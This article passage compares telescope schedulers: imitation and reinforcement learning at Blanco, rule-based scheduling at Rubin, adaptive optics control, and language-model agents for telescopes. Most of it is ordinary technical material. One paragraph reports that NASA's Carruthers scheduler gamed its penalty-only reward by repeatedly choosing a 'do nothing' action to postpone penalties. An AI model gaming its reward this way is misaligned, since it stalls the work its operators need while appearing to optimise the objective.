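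In the published comparisons, obstac is the closest stand-in for a human, but not a very close one. An astronomer working by hand might do worse than obstac on a clear night, because of the bookkeeping, and better on a partly cloudy one, by pointing the telescope at clear sky.

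## Could a trained scheduler do better than the rules it copied?

The network on the Blanco telescope learned by predicting obstac's choices, good and bad, so nothing in its training pushed it to improve on them.

A copy can still beat its expert in a limited way. Suppose an expert chooses well nine times in ten and makes a random mistake the tenth time. A program that always takes the expert's most probable action would choose well every time. But obstac followed written rules, so its mistakes were probably consistent, and a good copy reproduces those.

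To improve on obstac, the group plans to use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect rewards instead of copying an expert.

### Rewards that arrive later

Yatawatta (2024), in *Reinforcement learning*, an overview for astronomers, explains that the user is free to define the reward for each action, provided that a higher reward means being closer to the goal. The policy doesn't simply take the action with the highest immediate reward. It aims for the highest return, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

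return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting accounts for uncertainty about future rewards and keeps their sum finite even if they never end.

In an invented example, the telescope is observing fields that are sinking in the west, where an exposure has a t_eff of 0.60 and falling. Fields overhead would give 0.90, but slewing to them takes four minutes, as long as two exposures. Each ten-minute block has room for five exposures, and the reward is the total t_eff of the exposures taken.

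| Block | Stay in the west | Make the long slew |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 | 3 × 0.90 = 2.7 |
| Second | 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 | 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 |
| Third | 5 × 0.52 = 2.6 | 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 |
| Return with γ = 0.9 per block | 7.6 | 10.4 |

A scheduler that looks only ten minutes ahead stays in the west, but one that compares returns makes the slew. The Blanco network made too few long slews, so reinforcement learning might help with this sort of decision.

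Many methods learn such values by estimating a number called Q for each action, the return to expect after taking it:

Q(now, action) = reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

Yatawatta illustrates this with a small maze where each move loses 1 point and reaching the exit earns 100. With γ at 0.9, the final move is worth 100, the move before it −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, and the one before that −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1. Moves that earn nothing by themselves gain value because they lead to the exit. In the same way, a slew can gain value from the good exposures overhead that it makes possible.

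The discount factor, γ, has to suit the length of the task. At about 30 exposures an hour, with a γ of 0.9 per exposure, a reward an hour away counts for about 4 percent of its value and will barely affect the policy's choices. With a γ of 0.99, the same reward counts for 74 percent.

### What the archive leaves out

A program can learn a game by playing it millions of times and losing most of them, but nobody will let a program learn to schedule a 4-metre telescope by failing that often.

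The DES archive is free to use, but it records only what obstac did. Each of its 80,219 decisions comes with the measured result of one action, out of as many as 30,400 possible ones. If obstac photographed an eastern field at 1 a.m., the archive can't show how good an image of a western field would have been at that time. A program that learns only from these records has to estimate the value of every action obstac didn't take. If it then takes the action with the highest estimate, it will often pick one it has overrated, and the archive has no image that could correct the mistake.

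Telescope scheduling has a great advantage here because pointing the telescope elsewhere doesn't change the sky, whereas a different move in chess brings a different reply. If the telescope had observed another field at midnight, the Moon, the seeing and the clouds would have been the same. Only the telescope's position, its filter, the timing and the list of finished exposures would have changed, and a program can work those out.

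Hur and colleagues plan to add counterfactual trajectories to the recorded nights, meaning sequences of exposures that obstac could have taken but didn't. They would estimate the rewards with the formulas they already use to score simulated nights. For example, training might start from a real situation at 1 a.m., try a long slew that obstac didn't make, follow the new schedule for half an hour and add up its estimated t_eff. If the total were higher than the total without the slew, training would make the slew more probable.

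The hypothetical sequences would stay close to the recorded ones. Five consecutive choices from 30,400 actions give about 2.6 × 10²² possible sequences, far too many to search blindly. Hur and colleagues also expect this training to reduce the drift they saw on simulated nights, because the policy would practise in situations its own choices had produced.

It seems a sensible plan, but it inherits the assumptions behind the estimates:

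- With cloud assumed to be uniform, dodging a cloud earns no extra reward, so the policy can't learn to do it.
- The seeing values are only interpolations between that night's exposures.
- The correction to the predicted sky brightness comes from exposures in the same filter within an hour, if there are any. Otherwise it comes from other filters, with a fitted offset. If obstac had spent two hours in z, the value of a hypothetical g exposure would depend on measurements in z.
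- Without simulated interruptions, putting off a field until later looks safer than it is.

Training on estimates also makes their errors more harmful. If a program picked the exposure with the highest t_eff estimate from ten equally good ones, and the errors were independent with the typical scatter of 0.064, that exposure would look about 0.10 better than it was. Errors at the same moment are partly shared, so the real effect should be smaller, but reinforcement learning tends to favour exposures whose t_eff is overestimated. Behaviour cloning avoided this because it never used t_eff in training.

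Staying close to obstac's schedules limits the damage from bad estimates, since the estimates are most reliable there. It also limits how much the new policy can improve, because the method may never find the best schedule for a night if that schedule looks nothing like obstac's. Hur and colleagues plan to compare the new policies with the imitation network, both in simulation and on the telescope, which should show whether the extra training helps.

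### Schedulers trained in simulation

Fermilab researchers had tried reinforcement learning on telescope scheduling a few years earlier. *Self-Driving Telescopes* (Terranova, Nord and colleagues, 2023) used 309,599 simulated observations from Stone Edge, a small observatory in California. The simulation had no weather, and the program never ran on a real telescope. The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q, and set the reward to t_eff multiplied by the exposure time. The best version collected 87 ± 6 percent of the attainable reward, compared with 39 ± 12 percent for choosing at random.

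That is much better than chance, but it isn't evidence of planning. Terranova and colleagues scaled the rewards separately in each situation, so a rule that always took the best immediate exposure would have scored 100 percent. They also used a low discount factor, 0.8. At one exposure every two minutes, a reward an hour away would count for about 0.1 percent as much as an immediate one.

*GRRIS* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) schedules several telescopes at one site, dividing the fields among them. It scores a schedule by adding up the airmass of each telescope's exposures and taking the highest total, so lower is better. In simulations with three telescopes, GRRIS scored 14.22, which was 22 percent below the 18.32 of a greedy rule that always chose the next observation that added the least airmass. With five telescopes its score was only 4 percent lower than the greedy rule's, and with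 ten it was about twice as high, at 39.91 against 19.56.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GRRIS is still the better choice with ten telescopes because it plans in about half a second, while the greedy rule takes 50 seconds. Choosing the faster method makes sense in an emergency, but each plan covered half an hour of observing, so waiting 50 seconds for a much better one seems reasonable. The 22 percent is also a flattering comparison, because GRRIS beat OR-Tools, Google's free optimisation software, by only 11 percent in the three-telescope test, where OR-Tools scored 15.99 (lower is better).

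The same group turned to urgent follow-up observations in *Solving Online Resource-Constrained Scheduling for Follow-Up Observation in Astronomy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Their program, ROARS, starts with a complete schedule and improves it by moving one task at a time. They score the results by slowdown, which is the time from an exposure's requested start to its end, divided by its length. A ten-minute exposure that starts on time has a slowdown of 1, and one that starts half an hour late has a slowdown of 4.

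ROARS had an average slowdown of 7.34, less than half the 15.49 of the best simple rule that handled requests as they arrived. It also did slightly better than a rule that had every request in advance, which scored 7.82. But that rule simply took the shortest tasks first, so a better planner with the same information might well have beaten ROARS. These tests also took place only in simulation.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMR*, compared their radio telescope scheduler with a stronger rule, a greedy one that looks ahead and that they had tuned. Their program used the available time about 10 percent better than the rule did, again only in simulation. This gain is smaller than the others report, and perhaps a more realistic guide to what learning adds once someone has put effort into the rules.

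### Schedulers that reached a telescope

Reinforcement learning had scheduled real observations before the Blanco run. Cao, Hu and colleagues tested their program on a pair of telescopes at Muztaga observatory in western China. They described the test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Scheduling of Ground-based Astronomical Observations*, published in August 2025, ten months before the Blanco run.

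Cao and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a pointer network, which picks the next item from a list of any length. The program produces a schedule, scores it and compares the score with a baseline. If the baseline is 10, a score of 12 makes all the schedule's choices slightly more probable, while a score of 8 makes them less probable. Good choices appear more often in good schedules, so their probabilities rise over many attempts without anyone having to identify them. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review of the field, the score balanced the signal-to-noise ratio of the images against completing the observations.

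At Muztaga, the program completed 24.1 percent more tasks under the same observing conditions and raised the total signal-to-noise ratio by 45.8 percent. Some of the increase in signal-to-noise must come from completing more tasks. If the total is a simple sum over completed tasks, the average per task rose by about 17 percent. These are large improvements, and they come from real images, but they apply to working through a list of targets. A survey like DES also has to fill a map evenly over several years.

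NASA relies on reinforcement learning more heavily. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) describes the default scheduler of a spacecraft launched in September 2025 to study the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. The spacecraft's camera also has to observe stars of known brightness for calibration. Choosing those stars is hard because pointing in some directions leaves the solar panels short of sunlight or overheats the spacecraft.

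The program builds a schedule from activity blocks, which are sequences of images that people can check in advance. It masks any block that would break a power or temperature limit, much as the Blanco program masks finished exposures. After about five hours of training, it generates 50 complete schedules and keeps the best one that meets every requirement. Two teams then check that schedule before anyone sends it to the spacecraft.

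For a two-month plan, the program scored 189.94 on a measure of expected calibration error, where lower is better. That was about 25 percent lower than the 252.64 scored by the best of three simpler rules. The program also spent less of its time on calibration stars, 30.7 percent compared with 37.2 percent, which left more for studying the atmosphere. For a one-month plan, its score was only 4 percent lower than the best rule's. Planning ahead may matter more in a longer schedule, but two plans are too few to settle that.

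The spacecraft is a real observatory in daily use, so this is strong evidence that people can trust a learned scheduler with an expensive instrument. Its scheduling problem differs from the Blanco telescope's, however, because space has no clouds or seeing and the program can plan weeks ahead. Zhang, Craig and Waldrop also retrain the program when a requirement changes, so it only has to solve the current schedule, whereas a network on Cerro Tololo has to handle whatever conditions the next night brings.

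### Why correcting blur is easier

Reinforcement learning has also sharpened a telescope's images in real observations through adaptive optics, which reduces the blur from the atmosphere. A sensor measures how the air has distorted the light from a star, and a mirror changes shape to cancel the distortion, hundreds of times a second. The correction is always slightly out of date because the air has moved by the time the mirror responds.

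In *On-sky demonstration of reinforcement learning for adaptive optics control*, Nousiainen, Chambouleyron and colleagues (2026) tested a controller called PO4AO on a 1.52-metre telescope at the Observatoire de Haute-Provence in France. One of PO4AO's two neural networks learns to predict the next sensor reading, and the other learns mirror commands that should make the remaining distortion small. The reward is the negative of the squared distortion, so a perfectly corrected wave of light would score zero.

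PO4AO beat a standard controller in every published comparison from three nights in June and September 2025. The comparisons measured the Strehl ratio, the peak brightness of a star's image as a share of what a perfect telescope would give. For the bright star Vega, PO4AO reached 26.5 percent on the second night and the standard controller reached 18.2 percent. For the faintest star shown, PO4AO reached 18.9 percent and the standard controller 9.9 percent.

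On the first two nights, Nousiainen and colleagues left the standard controller's strength at one fixed setting for every star, which put it at a disadvantage. On the third night they tuned it by hand and ran it through faster software, but PO4AO still did better, 13.3 percent to 8.0 percent. They couldn't explain why the images differed so much when the sensor readings differed only a little, and they want more nights to confirm the result. The advantage still looks real, because PO4AO was running on slower software that skipped about 5 percent of its steps.

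Survey scheduling is unlikely to follow easily. PO4AO makes 500 decisions a second, so in about 2 minutes and 8 seconds it makes as many as the Blanco network's training data contain. After each decision, the sensor measures how well it worked. The controller plans only four steps ahead, or 8 milliseconds, and a bad command spoils a tiny fraction of one image, so it can experiment without doing much harm. At the start of each night, it spends 40 seconds adding random noise to a standard controller's commands to collect examples of bad corrections as well as good ones. It then updates itself every two seconds as conditions change.

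A survey scheduler makes about 30 decisions an hour, and the harm from a repeated mistake may appear only at the end of the season, as a gap in the survey's sky coverage. Nobody can repeat the same season with a different policy to find out which decisions caused the gap.

Even PO4AO needs usable examples to start learning from. Halonen, Nousiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo Closed-Loop Bootstrapping for Reinforcement Learning Based AO Control*, found in simulations that it fails in very poor seeing with a highly sensitive sensor, because the standard controller can't provide those examples. They solve this by creating artificial turbulence with the telescope's own mirror and training on that first. The Blanco group's hypothetical schedules would similarly supply experience that the existing controller never produced. But a mirror can physically reproduce the distortion and let the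 sensor measure the result, whereas the Blanco group has to calculate what its missing exposures would have been worth.

### What should the reward be?

Adaptive optics has an obvious quantity to minimise, the remaining distortion, but a survey doesn't. Hur and colleagues acknowledge that t_eff doesn't fully describe a schedule's scientific value, and that uniform depth and the balance between filters also matter. Terranova and colleagues likewise warn that a single measure of image quality may not represent a problem with several goals.

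A policy trained only on t_eff might spend the dark hours on z exposures and leave the g exposures unfinished. It would also favour fields that pass overhead and neglect those near the northern edge of the map, and better training would strengthen both tendencies.

One possible remedy is to reward added depth less in fields that already have plenty. For example, the reward could be the increase in the square root of a field's total t_eff, counted separately in each filter. Adding 0.9 to a field with a total of 4 would give a reward of √4.9 − √4, or 0.21. Adding only 0.5 to a blank field would give √0.5, or 0.71, so the telescope would observe the blank field first. The square root has some scientific basis, since the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the effective exposure time. But it is still a choice, and a stronger penalty for unevenness would produce a different map.

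Huang and colleagues make such choices openly. Their reward is roughly

reward = value of the observing time − λ₁ × slew time − λ₂ × time spent changing instruments − other penalties

Someone has to set each λ (lambda), the weight of a penalty. In simulations for the Rubin Observatory, researchers instead let a program learn the weights of hand-written scoring terms, but the program still needed an overall goal to judge those weights by. Reinforcement learning therefore still needs the human judgment that went into obstac over the years, but moves much of it from the rules into the reward.

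A reward can also fail in ways its designers didn't expect. When Zhang, Craig and Waldrop used only penalties to train the Carruthers scheduler, it learned to pick the 30-second "do nothing" action repeatedly, because this put off the next penalty. They fixed the problem by rewarding improvements and adding a small penalty for doing nothing. Stalling is easy to spot in a schedule, but a survey can slowly fall behind in one filter without anyone noticing until that season's dark nights are gone.

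Imitation has the advantage that the network could copy, from obstac's records, a compromise between depth, evenness and filters that DES scientists had worked out over years, without anyone writing it down as a formula. Hur and colleagues haven't specified the reward for their next scheduler. If that reward leaves out part of the compromise, the new policy could beat obstac's average t_eff and still make a worse map.

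## How does the Rubin Observatory schedule itself, and what do its alerts ask of other telescopes?

Staff at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, on a mountain near the Blanco telescope in Chile, wrote the rules their scheduler uses to balance depth, evenness and speed. The scheduler doesn't copy past schedules. It has chosen hundreds of times more exposures than the Blanco network did in its published run, so it is a good test of how well hand-written rules can schedule a telescope.

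Rubin's main telescope has an 8.4-metre mirror and a 3,200-megapixel camera that photographs 9.6 square degrees at once, about three times as much sky as DECam. Its ten-year Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) began on the night of 29 June 2026, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update* (2026). Rubin plans to take around two million exposures in six filters and photograph each part of the southern sky about 800 times.

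The Feature Based Scheduler chooses these exposures. Its features are numbers that summarize things relevant to the choice, such as the sky brightness or the past coverage of a field. *Scheduling the LSST*, by Jones, Yoachim and colleagues, describes how the scheduler works and how it performed in its first months of observing. One of those colleagues, Eric Neilsen, had also worked on obstac.

It is unclear whether this program counts as AI. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (MacBride, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls it "machine-learning enabled", but neither that paper nor the one by Jones and colleagues describes anything that the program learns. The label may date from an earlier stage of the work. Naghib, Yoachim and colleagues set out the approach in *A Framework for Telescope Schedulers* (2019) and tried letting a program learn the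 weights of the scoring terms in simulation. In the version that Jones and colleagues describe, people define the terms and their weights in Python code.

### One cycle, about ten tiers

The scheduler repeats three steps all night. The observatory's control software sends it the latest telemetry, including the telescope's position and the state of the sky. The scheduler then requests an observation. After the camera takes it, the control software notifies the scheduler, which updates its record of the survey.

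The program decides what to request by going through a set of observing tasks. The largest is the wide map, which takes slightly more than 80 percent of the time and consists mostly of pairs of exposures about half an hour apart. Another is regular visits to five "deep drilling" fields, which get far more exposures than the rest of the sky. Other tasks cover twilight, special regions and targets of opportunity, which are urgent observations that interrupt the planned schedule after an alert.

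People arrange these tasks in tiers, about ten for the full survey. The program starts at the top and moves down only if no task in the higher tiers has a feasible observation. Tasks compete on score only within their own tier, so even a very high score can't move a second-tier task ahead of a first-tier one. Similarly, a field that obstac had eliminated at one step couldn't recover at the next.

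Some tasks involve little choice. A deep drilling sequence is a prepared list of exposures that the program requests when certain conditions hold, such as a time window and a maximum sky brightness. For the wide map, the telescope could go to any of about 1,500 pointings. The program compares these using basis functions, each of which gives every point on the sky a number for one consideration. The main three measure how deep an exposure would be compared with the best possible one under a dark sky, how long the slew would take, and how far the field is behind its target number of exposures.

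The program multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Jones and colleagues call the total a reward, though not in the sense used in reinforcement learning. The total scores only the next observation, and the program doesn't adjust itself to get higher totals.

### Two fields and three weights

Suppose that two fields are available and that the weights are 5 for depth, 0.1 for slew time and 1 for coverage:

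score = 5 × depth difference − 0.1 × slew time + 1 × missing exposures

The depth difference is in magnitudes and is negative when conditions are worse than the best possible. The slew time is in seconds. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth difference | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Slew time | 5 s | 25 s |
| Missing exposures | 1 | 5 |
| Depth term | −0.5 | −1.5 |
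| Slew term | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Coverage term | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Score | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The scheduler picks field B, despite the longer slew and the shallower image, because the survey has neglected it. At a slew weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, field A would score −0.5 and field B −1.5, so the scheduler would pick field A and the telescope would stay close to where it was. The choice changes at a weight of 0.15. Anyone with the table can work this out, which is much of the appeal of a scheduler like this one.

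Some basis functions are masks that remove parts of the sky from consideration. Rubin keeps the telescope at least 30 degrees from the Moon, as DES did, so the program would never consider field B if it were 20 degrees away. The limit also protects Rubin's camera, because pointing too close to the Moon can trip the camera's high-voltage supply, which takes more than half an hour to reset. Other masks cover Jupiter, Mars and Venus, positions too low in the sky, and a patch directly overhead where the mount has trouble tracking.

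### The record so far

Rubin's engineers first tried the scheduler on the sky in early 2022, on a smaller auxiliary telescope. Between May and September 2025 it chose over 20,000 science exposures for the main telescope, including more than 13,000 in the style of the wide map. It chose almost 50,000 more during early operations, which began that October. Rubin Observatory's *LSST Update 2026-07-17* (2026) reports that, with the ten-year survey under way, the telescope took another 2,669 exposures in one week of July 2026 despite clouds, wind and an approaching winter storm. By comparison, Hur and colleagues' paper on the Blanco network covers 149 exposures.

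These totals are strong evidence that the program can run a large telescope night after night. They are weaker evidence of how good its choices were, because Jones and colleagues don't compare it with any other scheduler on the same nights.

They did compare it with its own simulations. When they simulated only the periods when the telescope was working on the 2025 survey, the number of exposures came within roughly 10 percent of the real number, and the coverage looked similar. The Blanco replay matched its night more closely, but it covered five hours of good weather, while Rubin's simulations spanned months that included engineering tests, faults and clouds.

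Much of Rubin's mismatch came from the gaps between exposures. The simulator predicts the telescope's movement time well, but the control software adds about 1.6 seconds to a typical gap. Some gaps are many seconds longer, for reasons that Jones and colleagues haven't fully explained.

### The slew to the wrong field

Early in the commissioning of the big camera, the team wanted to photograph one field through a series of filters and then repeat the series. An observer got the scheduler to pick that field by first pointing the telescope at it, so that it needed the shortest slew. One night the telescope completed the first series but then moved to an unrelated field instead of repeating the series.

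The control system saves snapshots, each containing the telemetry that the scheduler received and a complete copy of the scheduler just after receiving it. Staff can load a snapshot to recreate the program at the moment of its decision, then repeat the choice and examine what went into it. Rubin Observatory's *Troubleshooting the Scheduling Algorithm* explains how.

That night the method nearly failed, because the system was saving only every other snapshot and the one for the second series was missing. The scheduling team happened to be online and spent several hours filling in the gaps until they could reproduce the slew. It occurred because the slew-time function needed a setting for each filter, and somebody had left out the last filter in the series. Without that setting, the program presumably gave no preference to the field that the telescope was already on.

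The team corrected the configuration the next day, and a few weeks later they changed the underlying code to make it easier to configure. They also began saving every snapshot.

A snapshot can be just as useful when the scheduler is not at fault. In another early test, the telescope used only two of the filters in a longer sequence. The snapshot showed that the scheduler had requested all of them, so the staff checked the later steps and found a limit on how often the camera could change filters. They raised the limit the same night.

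### Why part of the region set too soon

A second scheduling problem came from the design. On 12 November 2025, gravitational-wave detectors picked up a possible collision, named S251112cm, that seemed to involve an object lighter than the Sun, the first such candidate made public. The area with a 90 percent chance of containing the source covered 1,220 square degrees, or about 127 Rubin fields. The observatory's advisers decided to search the most probable part of it for a new source of light.

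They asked for one exposure of each field in g and one in i. The telescope went through the region in g first, and by the time it came back for i, part of the region had set. MacBride and colleagues report that it covered 849 square degrees in g on the first night but only 755 in i. It observed the rest in i the following night. If the source is fading, the delay makes the two images harder to compare, because a difference between them could come from the source's colour or from the extra day of fading.

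To see what went wrong, suppose a region is divided into four strips from west to east, each strip takes 20 minutes in one filter, and the westernmost sets in an hour. Photographing the whole region in g takes 80 minutes, so the western strip sets before the telescope can photograph it in i. Photographing the western strip in both filters first would take only 40 minutes. The team has since changed the scheduler to split large regions into smaller pieces and photograph them in roughly this order.

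The settings contained no mistakes this time, but the designers hadn't expected such a large region, and their instructions didn't suit it. Something similar happened in July 2025 with the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS. The staff wanted four exposures in each of five filters and assumed that the telescope would take all four before changing filter. Instead, the program went through the five filters four times. The 15 extra filter changes took about 90 seconds each, wasting about 22.5 minutes in total.

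### Rules or a trained network?

Hur and colleagues could also save snapshots and use them to reproduce a strange choice exactly, though explaining it would be harder. Rubin's team found a missing setting for one filter, but no single weight in the network represents slews in that filter. The network's developers could vary the slew distance in the inputs and see how the scores changed, which would tell them how much it mattered in that situation. To correct the behaviour, they would probably have to add examples, retrain the network and check that nothing else had got worse.

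Rules have an even clearer advantage when the goals change. During the 2025 survey, Rubin's data team found that they needed more and sharper images to build templates, the reference pictures of the sky that software subtracts from new images to find what has changed. The scheduling team added a tier that, in good seeing, gives priority to regions without enough template images. A network trained by imitation couldn't have learned to do this, because no past schedule included it. When Rubin started, it had no past schedules to imitate. Reinforcement learning wouldn't need them, but someone would still have to add the new goal to the reward and retrain the network.

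The same template tier is also a good argument against hand-tuning. In a 6 December forum post, *Request to turn off template tier in NES until new revision cadence*, Schwamb (2026) asked the observatory's strategy committee to pause the tier in the North Ecliptic Spur, a region that matters for studying the solar system. The tier's target has risen from three exposures to six, and the survey is running less efficiently than planned. Together, these seem to move so many of the region's exposures into the first year that simulations show few or none there in the second. Astronomers need observations about a year apart to confirm the orbits of newly found objects, so the gap could badly limit what they learn from the early data.

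People could read every rule involved, but they still missed the problem until someone counted the exposures year by year. Around ten tiers compete for the same nights, so it is hard to predict how changing one will affect the others. The simulations did show the gap before it happened, though, and the proposed remedy is to switch off one tier in one region. With the Blanco network, people could remove the region's fields from the candidate list, but they couldn't switch off just one of the factors that led the network to choose them.

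Tuning by hand takes a lot of work. Since 2018, Rubin's team has produced more than 1,000 simulated surveys, which a committee and the wider astronomical community have used to debate the strategy. The Blanco network trained in half an hour, but much of Rubin's effort went into deciding what the survey should achieve, which DES scientists had already done for obstac.

Like obstac, Rubin's scheduler adapts during the night. It recalculates its scores from fresh telemetry, and in one 2025 test the staff used a mask to steer it away from parts of the sky exposed to high wind. A trained network could still do better where conditions interact in ways that nobody has thought to write down. Rubin's irregular gaps between exposures might be such a case, since a model trained on the observatory's logs could perhaps predict them better than the current simulator.

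That would mean learning one piece of the problem and leaving the choice of field to the rules. Rubin is already trying something similar with the system that keeps the telescope's optics in shape, for which staff tested trained algorithms in July 2026. For scheduling, rules seem the better choice at Rubin for now because its goals have changed so often. Imitation makes more sense for a telescope with years of good records, stable goals and nobody available to write and maintain a scheduler.

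### How many alerts is Rubin sending?

Rubin also creates work for other telescopes. When its software subtracts a template from a new image and finds something that has moved, appeared or changed in brightness, Rubin sends out an alert. Rubin takes an image and moves on, so astronomers often need another telescope to identify an object, for example by splitting its light into a spectrum.

The public stream started on 24 February 2026 with about 800,000 alerts, which went out within about two minutes, according to Astronomy's *Rubin Observatory is rocking*. Rubin was then following a special observing plan to produce many alerts and test the system at full scale. It ended that plan two days later, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026). Corder (2026), in *NOIRLab Science Programs*, reports a peak of more than two million alerts in a single night.

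The most common figure is larger. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), a copy of NOIRLab's press release, puts Rubin's output at "as many as seven million alerts" each night. At about a thousand images a night, that would be 7,000 alerts per image.

The weekly summit reports give much lower numbers. In the July week with the storm, the software sent about 1.4 million reliable detections from 337 processed exposures, or roughly 4,200 per exposure. Those 337 were about an eighth of the week's science exposures, probably because much of the sky still lacked templates. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) lists 23,301 detections from 17 exposures, but that week was unusual because the telescope had been closed for eleven nights while engineers repaired the camera's cooling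 system. The reports count only detections that passed quality checks, so there may have been more alerts, but seven million a night still looks like a target rather than a typical total for 2026.

Even the lower volume is far more than other telescopes can check one by one. At the July rate, a single DECam exposure would cover the positions of about 1,300 detections from one Rubin image. Many detections are not real objects. When Rubin followed up an earlier gravitational-wave candidate in July 2025, using DECam images as templates, its software found about 25,000 apparent changes per exposure, even after removing the obvious flaws. The staff gave up on going through them and instead looked at candidates that teams using DECam had already reported.

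### From an alert to another telescope

NOIRLab has built a chain of programs that turns the alert stream into a manageable number of observations. *First NSF NOIRLab Follow-Up Observations Triggered by NSF–DOE Rubin Alerts*, published on 10 March 2026 by AURA, the association that manages NOIRLab, describes the chain's first complete runs.

ANTARES, the first program, sorts the alerts into categories, and astronomers subscribe to the kinds of object they study. The selected alerts go to GOATS, a web tool where users can choose targets and request observations. The requests then go to AEON, a network that includes the Blanco telescope, the nearby 4.1-metre SOAR telescope, the two Gemini telescopes and Las Cumbres Observatory's telescopes around the world. Software then processes the data for the astronomers who requested the observations.

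The runs found four supernovae, according to Universe Today's *Rubin Alert Leads to First Follow-Up Observations and Detection of Four Supernovae*. This shows that the connections work, although the conditions were favourable. A Rubin Observatory planning document required every telescope to be observing, every component to be online and people to be available. It named SOAR, Gemini and Las Cumbres for the follow-up, but not the Blanco telescope.

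Corder counts 18 responses to alerts and lists DECam, a camera on the Blanco telescope, among the instruments used. According to slides by Matheson (2026), the telescope's infrared camera is already in the AEON network and DECam will join soon. Las Cumbres supplies the robotic scheduling software that manages AEON's requests for both SOAR and Blanco, so automated follow-up on Blanco doesn't depend on the new AI system.

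### Would a learned scheduler make the response faster?

Rubin's own responses to alerts from other observatories give some idea of where the time goes. MacBride and colleagues report when staff submitted each request and when the telescope took its first exposure:

| Target | From request to first exposure | Reported cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated event, July 2025 | 11 minutes | Staff were still enabling the configuration |
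| Comet 3I/ATLAS, July 2025 | 30 minutes | Planned exposures stayed in the queue so that staff could check the new ones |
| S250725j, July 2025 | 12 minutes | None given |
| S251112cm, November 2025 | 56 minutes | Staff were installing a special configuration |

In the simulated event, the first exposure began 100 seconds after the scheduler had processed the alert. For S251112cm, nearly two and a half days passed before anyone submitted the request by hand, followed by a further wait of 56 minutes. The program that evaluates alerts wasn't running when the signal arrived, and the event didn't meet the automatic criteria anyway. A better method of choosing fields would have barely shortened the delay. MacBride and colleagues, who include Drlica-Wagner, ask instead for alerts that software can read, better warnings to the staff at the telescope, and clear rules about who decides.

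These were early trials, and the delays should shrink with practice. The ten-year survey's first target of opportunity came in July 2026, after a detection by IceCube, a neutrino observatory in Antarctica.

A scheduler could be more useful after the request has arrived, when the telescope has several observations to choose from. For example, the Blanco telescope might have one request for a supernova that will stay bright for weeks and another for a possible collision of neutron stars that may be too faint to see by tomorrow. If both are equally high in the sky and equally far from where the telescope is pointing, it should observe the possible collision first.

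The Blanco network couldn't make that choice, because its inputs don't include how quickly an object fades or how likely an alert is to be real. People could force the decision by leaving only the urgent field on the list, but then they would be doing the scheduling. Its training didn't prepare it for the choice either, because Hur and colleagues left out the nights that DES spent only on supernovae. Even those nights would have taught it only to revisit known fields on a regular schedule, not to interrupt its observations for an alert.

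Their paper also reports no test on real or simulated alerts. The simulated tests of ROARS are better evidence that learning can help with urgent requests.

Large gravitational-wave regions would probably benefit most. To cover the 850 square degrees that Rubin searched for S251112cm, DECam would need about 280 exposures in each filter. At the pace of DES, that would take more than nine hours per filter, whereas Rubin covered most of the area in both filters in about three hours. The Blanco telescope couldn't finish such a region before parts of it set, so the order of the fields would determine how much of the most probable area it reached. The network's tendency to stay near its current pointing could reduce that amount if the most probable fields lay far apart.

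## Can language-model agents run a telescope?

Astronomers in China have connected language-model agents to working telescopes. These agents can take a request in ordinary words, have a plan drawn up and send it to the control system. But in the systems published so far, conventional programs do most of the calculating, and there is little evidence from real observations about how good the agents' own decisions are.

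A large language model produces text. It becomes an agent when another program lets it use tools. The model writes the name of a tool and its settings, and the program runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then answers the user or calls another tool. A tool might look up the weather or start an exposure.

The Blanco network only scores patches of sky, so it can't process an astronomer's request to add a new supernova tonight or an engineer's note that a camera is faulty. A language-model agent can read both, but it isn't a natural choice for calculating what is above the horizon.

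In *StarWhisper Telescope*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Qwen-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for ten galaxies to observe from Beijing on a January night, all more than 30 degrees above the horizon. It listed 12 targets, most of them famous, with times such as "evening" and "early morning". Two of them weren't galaxies. The Owl Nebula is the glowing shell of a dying star, and Melotte 111 is a star cluster. A third, the Virgo Cluster, is far too big for one image. That model dates from December 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but a short program can calculate rising times exactly with very little computing.

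### A plan that starts with a sentence

StarWhisper Telescope leaves such calculations to other programs. It runs the Nearby Galaxy Supernovae Survey, which looks for exploding stars with ten amateur telescopes at four sites in China. When an observer asks for a plan, the language model calls a planning tool, which schedules each telescope's night by a fixed procedure.

The tool works from a list of 3,772 galaxies, which Wang and colleagues cut from 11,443 by removing faint ones and near-duplicates. It divides the night into slots long enough for the exposures and the slew. For each slot, it considers galaxies within about two hours of their highest point and picks the southernmost, because southern galaxies are above the horizon for the shortest time. It then removes that galaxy from the list so that no other telescope repeats it. Observers can change the two-hour window or add a target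 by asking in words, but the language model doesn't pick the galaxies.

After an astronomer reviews the plan, the system sends it to N.I.N.A., a program popular with amateur astronomers, which points the telescope, focuses it and takes the images.

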